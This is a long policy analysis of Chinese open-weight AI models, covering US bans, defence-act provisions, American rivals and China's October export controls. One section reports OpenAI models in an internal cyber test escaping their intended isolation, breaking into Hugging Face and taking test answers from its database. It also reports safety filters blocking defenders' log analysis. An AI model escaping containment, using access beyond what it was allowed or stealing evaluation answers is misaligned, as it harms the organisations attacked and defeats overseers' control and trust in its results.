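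Those who want restrictions answer that the low prices are the problem. In a document of 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton's office described customers drifting to Chinese models as a "good enough" substitute, and argued that the world should build on American ones, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". If state support holds Chinese prices down, as the House chairmen claim, the competition may end when the support does, and in the meantime it discourages American companies from making open models. An American open model could put the same pressure on prices without dependence on Chinese models. In July no American open model came close to K3. Amazon has since published Ergo, so a ban would now remove less competition than it would have in the summer, but it would still remove a lot.

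### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the calculations inside it, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version. With a closed model, they see only the replies, and the company can change the model from one week to the next. The signatories of the July letter argue that access to the weights makes AI safer, just as open-source software became safer because so many programmers could read it.

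The analogy with software is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Amodei, who agrees with much of the letter, rejects its assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Sherman warns that a broad ban could stop American companies and universities from even testing Chinese models, which would leave the US government knowing less about the technology it was worried about. An exemption for research would avoid this, so the warning is a stronger reason for such an exemption than for leaving every commercial use alone.

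### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, a company used a Chinese model to defend itself against a real attack. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could attack software, and had switched off the usual filters to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they got out through a flaw in another company's software and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

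Hugging Face's automated monitoring detected the intrusion. To work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done, its staff first turned to commercial models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

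The team switched to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They used it to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of days. The analysis did not send the credentials outside the company. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack.

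Anthropic's filters were working as designed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In late June, after the US government objected to a way around the filters, Anthropic added another filter, which it said would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding. That filter may or may not have been the one that stopped Hugging Face.

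Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Sacks said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle only made the United States less competitive. Sherman pointed out that Hugging Face could not have used GLM under a ban.

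The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model on their own machines before an attack starts. Hugging Face recommends this, and adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident is weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure that it tried an American or European open model, and one might have been good enough for reading logs.

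Closed laboratories can also relax their filters for customers they trust. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for such customers. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that admitting a company after it has been attacked doesn't help the next victim, since nobody can list future targets. Anthropic's equivalent programme covers about 150 organisations, and Hugging Face had not qualified. But most companies would also struggle to copy what Hugging Face did. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says the company was "very lucky" to have the equipment to run almost any open model at full size.

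The episode provides very little evidence about whether Chinese models are safe. GLM read attack code without refusing because no provider was filtering the requests, and it would do the same for an attacker. The job also required little trust because the model only had to read files on servers that Hugging Face controlled, and staff could check its conclusions against the logs. A company that let GLM write its software or manage its accounts would be relying on it far more.

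Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking in the same discussion as Webster, doubts that open models help defenders on balance. A defender has to protect every system in an organisation, whereas a criminal needs only one way in and can start using a new model the day it appears. Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. These are serious objections to publishing very dangerous models, in China or anywhere else, but they are not reasons to stop Hugging Face from using a model that criminals already had.

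### Who a ban would bind

Amodei wrote that an American ban would do nothing about misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Developers in Brazil or Germany would still have the models, and American companies competing with them would pay more for AI.

This is a strong argument against a ban that aims to stop crime or slow China down. It is weaker against the narrower bans that the House chairmen propose for federal contractors and critical infrastructure. Removing a model that might behave badly inside an American power station protects that station even if the rest of the world keeps using the model. The case for these narrower bans then depends on how likely the bad behaviour is and whether avoiding it is worth the extra cost.

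The opponents of a ban disagree about what to do instead. The Little Tech Association wants "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", but doesn't specify exactly what it would restrict. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every powerful model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. Amodei also wants mandatory testing, and thinks it would need China's participation to work. Sacks rejects the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China carried on without such delays. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also published by Just Security, argues for combining tests with restrictions on Chinese models.

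### Why foreigners draw their own conclusion

For users outside the United States, the most persuasive argument for open models is that the US government has restricted access to models from American companies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted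 partners.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Z.ai used the order to advertise, posting that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". After the reversal, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Security researchers argued in an open letter, covered by The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026), that the order was hurting the people who protect the internet.

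A bank in Toronto or a ministry in Jakarta has to depend on a foreign company for its best AI. If it uses a closed American model, it can lose access in an afternoon through no fault of its own. If it downloads a Chinese model, it can keep using that copy even if relations with Beijing collapse. An American politician worried about dependence on China is comparing a Chinese model with a domestic one, while the bank and the ministry are choosing between two foreign suppliers.

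That holds only if the bank runs the model itself, because a provider in California would have to obey Washington just as Anthropic did. Those who distrust Washington also have alternatives to Chinese models. Triolo mentioned the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere alongside the Chinese developers, and the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage called for Korean models in response. Japan was considering OpenAI. Leicht added that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

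### Whether demand rose afterwards

Several news reports linked the June order to a surge of interest in open models. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. But the order came on the evening of Friday 12 June, so most of that fall must have had other causes. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter that week were already Chinese. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, and its figures leave out anyone who buys directly from Anthropic or runs a model at home.

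Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the following Monday, but the company had just released GLM-5.2, which would probably have raised them anyway. Investors' hopes are also a poor measure of how much the models are used. The rest of the evidence consists of predictions and anecdotes. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, told AFP, whose story eNCA ran, that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative.

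A week-by-week comparison of foreign and American customers before and after 12 June would be better evidence, because the order gave foreigners a particular reason to leave. Even that comparison would become hard to interpret after five weeks, when the release of K3 gave everyone a reason to try a Chinese model. Demand for open models was clearly growing before Washington acted. The order may well have added to it, but none of these figures measures by how much.

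## The case for limiting government use and building rivals

Supporters of a third, intermediate position would keep Chinese models out of government and military systems, leave companies and individuals free to use them, and help American developers publish open models good enough to win those users over. By late 2026, US policy was close to this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, October 2026) described a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and investment in American open models, with no general ban.

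### Why government is a special case

A government choosing software for its own offices is a customer, and can refuse a supplier without forbidding anyone else to buy from it. Its systems hold tax records, personnel files and military plans, so a foreign intelligence service has more reason to tamper with a model there than with one in a holiday-rental chatbot. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, wanted "a clear firewall between foreign adversary AI and the US government", according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

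Agencies also give up fairly little, because they can pay for closed American models, which are stronger. The start-ups' complaint about a "tax on intelligence" hardly applies to agencies. Private users would lose much more from a ban.

For users outside government, the answer is to build rival models. American procurement law does not apply to a bank in Jakarta, but the bank might switch to a better American model without anyone having to enforce it. The House chairmen, who want more restrictions than limits on government use, also support building rivals. The first group of recommendations in their November report is headed "Build the American Alternative" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

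### Early bans on DeepSeek

Governments began by restricting DeepSeek, within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia issued orders restricting it, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would have restricted DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices (Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025)).

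Virginia's order covered state networks and devices that the state owned or leased. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor's reasons included possible access to users' data by the Chinese government and studies that had found unencrypted data transmission. These objections are mostly to the app and don't apply to a copy of R1 on a state-owned server, which sends no data to DeepSeek.

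The most important choice in drafting a rule on open-weight models is what it covers. Legislators can ban only the developer's own service, ban the developer's models wherever they run, or extend that ban to derivative models and products made by other companies. Banning only the service stops data from going to China but does not address behaviour trained into the weights, some of which may survive retraining.

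The Senate bill S. 765 is narrowly drafted. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it would cover only the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund. An agency could probably still use DeepSeek's weights through Microsoft or on its own machines.

Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed a broader measure, the No Adversarial AI Act, in June 2025. It would have a federal council publish a list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would restrict agencies' use of the listed systems (Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025)). The council would update the list every 180 days, so Congress would not need to pass a new law for each new developer. The bill had apparently not passed by October 2026,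 when Moolenaar, who leads the effort in the House, described what it would do "if passed" in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

### The fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress did restrict the military's use of AI, through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which was enacted in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring covered AI systems, including those of DeepSeek and High Flyer, or systems from covered nations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the ban extends to contractors and that the defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research. Section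 6604 directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

Sources differ on how far section 1532 reaches beyond DeepSeek. WilmerHale describes a ban on AI from all four adversary countries. The legal database AGORA's entry, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, limits "covered artificial intelligence" to DeepSeek, High Flyer and associated entities. It places companies that are on certain lists or under foreign influence in a separate category, "covered artificial intelligence companies". Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes DeepSeek as the main target but the full definition as wider. A cautious contractor would assume that WilmerHale's broad reading applies.

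Freshfields compares Section 1532 to the 2019 defence act's ban on Huawei equipment. That ban was broader in one respect, because agencies could not sign contracts with a company that used the equipment anywhere in its business, even for private customers. Section 1532 covers only AI that a contractor uses in performing a defence or intelligence contract, so the contractor can still run Qwen for its other work.

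The Pentagon also keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies. By June 2026 the list had 188 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, and a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June (Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026)). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. The ban has little direct effect on Alibaba's Qwen weights, because downloading them doesn't require a contract with the company. The listing also seems likely to make Alibaba a covered company under section 1532, which could matter more.

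### The order to civilian agencies

For the rest of the federal government, the main rule is the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek. The order was originally dated 24 July and became public in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It rests on a 2018 law under which a council of federal officials reviews risky suppliers and recommends exclusions. The Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

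Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove their products from existing systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which makes it much broader than the app bans of 2025. It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. The Korea Times notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

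That phrase about third-party products is easy to apply to a product that contains R1, but could be hard to apply to one whose programmers asked DeepSeek to write a few functions. Contractors had a similar problem with an earlier order against the software company Acronis under the same law. The National Law Review wrote that they were left to speculate about what counted as prohibited "use", and advised them to make a reasonable inquiry into what they used and sold.

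China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of ignoring an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the order substantively harmed China's interests, but announced none.

### Proposals that would cover derivative models

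Both of the main proposals from 2026 would cover other companies' products that use Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban the purchase, deployment and use of models from ten developers: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. Zhou writes that it would also restrict derivative models, meaning those whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning (further training), distillation, quantisation or merging, so renaming a model would not exempt it.

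Section 1651 was not law in early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Senate committee's rule will bind the Pentagon only if its terms are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs. Negotiators often renumber sections, so a contractor can find the rule more reliably by its definition of a derivative model than by its number.

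The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would cover the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced it on 1 October 2026. According to Zhou, agencies could not use or buy models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or acquire software that relies on them, and would have to remove any such models they already have. The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

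### One renamed model under each rule

Suppose a software firm in Maryland downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, retrains it on government forms, names the result "Ledger", and sells a federal agency a program that uses it. The firm runs everything on American servers and has never dealt with Alibaba.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the firm would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's device order | Adopted February 2025 | Nothing, since it names only DeepSeek |
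| Section 1532, fiscal 2026 defence act | Law | For a Pentagon sale, find out whether Alibaba is covered; replace Ledger or ask for a waiver if so |
| Ban on contracts with listed companies | In force since 30 June 2026 | Nothing, because the Pentagon is not contracting with Alibaba |
| Homeland Security order | In force | Nothing, unless the product also uses DeepSeek |
| Section 1651, fiscal 2027 Senate bill | Proposal | Replace Ledger before selling to the Pentagon |
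| China FIREWALL Act | Proposal | Replace Ledger before selling to any federal agency, if Alibaba counts as an entity of concern |

The firm can therefore sell its program, which contains a retrained Qwen model, to the Department of Agriculture today. The order would prevent the sale if the firm had started from one of the small R1 models instead. Those are also retrained Qwen models, but DeepSeek developed them.

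A sale to the Pentagon is riskier. Even if Alibaba counts as a covered company under section 1532, the firm could argue that it developed Ledger itself, because AGORA's summary of the section refers to AI "developed by" particular companies and does not mention derivatives. Section 1651 would rule out that argument because it explicitly includes fine-tuning. The word "substantially" could still be disputed in other cases, but probably not in this one, since Ledger started with Qwen's weights.

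All of this depends on someone knowing where Ledger came from. The agency will mostly have to rely on what the firm says, because tracing a model's origin from the outside is a separate technical problem.

### Too weak or too strong

Critics who want more restrictions object that these rules protect agencies and leave everything else exposed. A power company with no federal contracts can run its control room on any model it chooses, so the House chairmen want a ban that covers critical infrastructure too. The rules have also been slow to arrive. The order to civilian agencies came eighteen months after R1's release and covers only one developer. It does not apply to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published three days after the order's original date.

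The complaint about speed and scope is fair, and a list that officials can update would address much of it. The objection about power companies challenges the whole position more strongly. If a hidden flaw in a model is dangerous in a government office, it is at least as dangerous in a private control room, where a failure may harm the public more. Supporters of the middle position could accept a narrow rule for such uses and keep the rest of their position, but they would then be restricting some private use.

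Other critics expect the rules to spread into the private market by themselves. Zhou warns of a "chilling effect" on firms that serve federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries. Most software companies want to sell everyone the same product. If Ledger is unacceptable to the Pentagon, its maker has to either maintain a second version built on another model or drop Qwen for all its customers. A small firm will often drop it. Zhou offers this as a possibility and names no company that has done so. The broadest rules are also not yet law.

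Some supporters of the rules would welcome this effect because it would give American open models more customers. But it weakens the claim that private use stays unrestricted. Legislators could limit the effect by applying the rules only to software that a contractor delivers to the government or uses in its government work, as section 1532 does. The Huawei ban reaches a contractor's whole business, so a version for AI would have a much greater effect.

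If the definition of a derivative model includes distillation, it could cover American rivals too. In 2025 Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek's R1 to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models, whose weights it published. Nvidia is American and built these models from Meta's Llama, but the Pentagon might still have to exclude them under the definition that Zhou describes, depending on how officials interpret "substantially". A rule that covers retrained Chinese weights is fairly easy to justify on security grounds, but it is harder to justify excluding a model because it learned from some Chinese answers, because its developer could read and filter them first.

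### American open models since July 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, described open models as valuable for start-ups, research and American influence abroad. It proposed giving academics and small companies better access to computing power, but left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights. The next month, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to open models at Ai2, the institute where Lambert worked.

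Lambert thought the country needed much more. That August he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which called for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs devoted to open models. Public funding has been small by comparison. Nvidia alone has invested about $800 million in one start-up, Reflection AI, according to Zhou. That is more than ten times what the National Science Foundation contributed to Ai2.

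Companies have built most of the rival models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Nvidia has released a series of Nemotron models, often with training data. Reflection AI published its first model, Beam, in early October 2026, for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Zhou reports that Nvidia was considering increasing its stake in Reflection or hiring its core team. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

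Government could also help as a buyer. Section 1646 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the same defence bill, would require the Pentagon to offer more models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and to write a four-year plan for this with specific goals for small suppliers. Section 1637 would require competition in AI purchases and protection against dependence on one vendor. Neither section specifically requires the Pentagon to include open models, but a developer such as Reflection would have a better chance of winning a contract if the Pentagon had to look beyond its existing suppliers and could not use the Chinese models that compete with Beam.

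### How American models compare

In August 2025, American open models trailed Chinese ones on quality but not on price. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at 58, compared with 59 for DeepSeek's updated R1 and 64 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The American model was much smaller than either. Hosting companies charged roughly 60 to 70 cents for a million output tokens from it, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. OpenAI and Alibaba both used the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any commercial use, and DeepSeek used the similarly permissive MIT licence.

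By December 2026 the best American open model, Ergo, was much closer to the leading models. On the index that Raschka uses, it is 14 points behind the Chinese K3.1 Pro, which is 31 points behind the best closed model. Ergo is about six months behind the closed models, one of which first reached its score on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. A closed model had matched the score of Kimi K3, the strongest open model of July, in April. Ergo therefore scores higher than K3, the Chinese model that caused so much alarm in the summer, but it arrived four months later, and Moonshot had published an improved version of K3 in the meantime.

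Some American models may cost less to run than Chinese ones. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token, both less than a quarter of K3's figures. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Beam would take up about 250 GB, a little over a sixth of K3's size. It would then fit on one machine with eight H100 chips, which costs about $16 an hour at Hyperstack's prices, while K3 needed four such machines. The saving only matters if Beam can do the work required, and its main use is in coding and agent tasks.

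American developers can also compete on licensing. K3's licence sets conditions on some large commercial uses, whereas a company can build a business on gpt-oss without asking OpenAI. A permissive licence on a model as good as Ergo would appeal to the cloud and software companies that Moonshot now wants to negotiate with.

The plan to build American rivals is weakest in its reliance on companies to keep publishing their best work. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Amazon rents out the servers, so both can profit from models they give away. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to closed models, so they have much less reason to publish strong open ones. Public funding would matter most if Nvidia or Amazon stopped publishing models, but so far it has been too small to replace them.

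American laboratories are also trying to slow their Chinese rivals. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, but had also lost it some revenue and caused some disruption to legitimate users. Zhou writes that Sacks thought such defences reduced the need for government action. If distillation contributed as much to Chinese models as the American agencies believe, the next Kimi and Qwen releases should show smaller improvements.

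## Why Beijing allows open releases and when it might stop

American plans to restrict Chinese models, or to win over their users, assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing them. The Chinese government could stop them but so far has not. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on the most advanced Chinese AI, but promised almost immediate approval for developers who publish their work openly.

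### Openness and control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials were encouraging open source well before large language models existed. Xi Jinping's phrase of July 2026, "open source and openness", goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The plan's drafters meant the sharing of software and research in general. They cannot have been thinking of open weights because, as Webster points out, Google researchers had published the paper behind today's language models only days earlier. In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and promised to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities.

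*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines a series of these policy documents and finds that officials repeatedly connect openness with three aims: gathering developers and companies around shared tools, settling technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology.

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot presented K3. The first of the speech's "four views" was about openness and common benefit. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. *Regulating open source* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, interpreted the speech to mean that China would not abandon open source, but that regulation was becoming a higher priority. Webster thinks Beijing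 has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Webster's more cautious reading fits how Chinese leaders usually talk about technology. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives the two "equal emphasis". Officials could cite the July speech to justify either allowing or forbidding the next Kimi release.

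### What the state gains

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces Beijing's support for open weights to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which left it two years behind. Money is short too: in 2025 America's four biggest technology groups put $350 billion or more into AI, and comparable Chinese companies put in under $40 billion. When a Chinese company publishes a model, programmers around the world improve and adapt it at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to it, and they need the help because it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

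Jin and colleagues looked for signs that American chip controls had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, which are copies of a project that programmers make to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States. The difference is what one would expect if the controls had this effect, but it is small. Forks also measure programmers' activity rather than the government's reasons for supporting open release.

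Open weights also offer Beijing a security benefit, because self-hosting suits ministries, banks and army units that handle secret data. At a meeting of legal experts in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

But neither security nor helping chipmakers requires publishing weights abroad. Moonshot could give K3 to the army and Huawei under contract and keep it from everyone else. Beijing needs foreigners to have the weights only if it wants their programming work or goodwill.

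Beijing clearly wants the goodwill. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. None is a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier. Money for development projects is slow and complicated to release, whereas poorer countries already have the models. Webster adds that people who build on Qwen may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies, and that cheap open models threaten American firms' high prices while Washington is trying to hold China back.

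### Why the companies publish

The companies also have their own reasons to release models openly. Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024, seven years after the state's AI plan had praised open source. Li Zixuan, a product director there, says the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li also told an interviewer that an unknown Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API".

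Webster notes that fame helps start-ups attract investors and engineers. Publishing the weights also eases their shortage of chips. A company with too few chips struggles to serve users while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, a provider in California can serve foreign users on the provider's own machines. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, also links open release to the need for more users at a time of chip controls and tighter finance.

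These motives can change without any order from Beijing. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business to protect, held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 before publishing weights again with Qwen 3.8. At the July conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society doubts that this lack of pressure will last as long as they think.

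### The July talks

The doubts come mainly from a Reuters story of 7 July 2026, which The Straits Times ran the next day as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). According to the story, the Commerce Ministry had led several meetings over the previous month about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

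Reuters relied on three unnamed people who knew about the discussions. Two said the proposed limits concerned both closed and more open models. Two said the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Nobody knew when the limits would take effect, or whether they would. Neither the government bodies nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

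Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for security professionals, because it could find flaws in Chinese software and Washington might use it against China. Beijing had also been tightening its hold on the industry all year. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June it introduced new rules for overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

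The meeting of legal experts that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court convened in May gives some idea of what officials might do. At the meeting, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls. Developers would normally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within strict limits. This was an academic's proposal, but on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explained similar ideas to a general audience.

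### The October export controls

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science published the first formal proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The AI technologies include large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export a banned technology at all, and need a licence to export a restricted one. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

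Companies already have to register before they export anything on the draft list. They must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. The registration is awkward to complete for a public upload, which has no particular recipient and often no price.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists three alternative thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or an ability that ranks in the world's top ten. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the second threshold but probably under the first. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ only after about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used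 for V3. The parameter threshold therefore matters more for mixture-of-experts models like Kimi.

A model that exceeded one of these limits would still be fairly easy to publish. The ministry explained its approach in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a long set of answers on ifeng.

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
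| As a small version running on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Export, with an automatic licence or similar shortcut |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
| It is already public | Outside the controls |

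A Chinese developer would thus find it easier to publish a restricted model worldwide than to install a closed one for a single bank in Singapore, which suggests that the spread of weights is not Beijing's main concern. But the rules would still ban the export of models of any size trained on what the state classes as "core data", and of AI that writes and alters malicious code. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would go on the restricted list.

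Early signs suggest that Beijing means what it says about easy approval. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, wrote on 22 October in Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered. In Stan's translation they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", but the Chinese is closer to meaning that they registered and then completed their open releases and foreign licensing. The account has good reason to reassure investors, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. Moonshot provided better evidence on 4 November by publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model so far, while the registration rule was in force.

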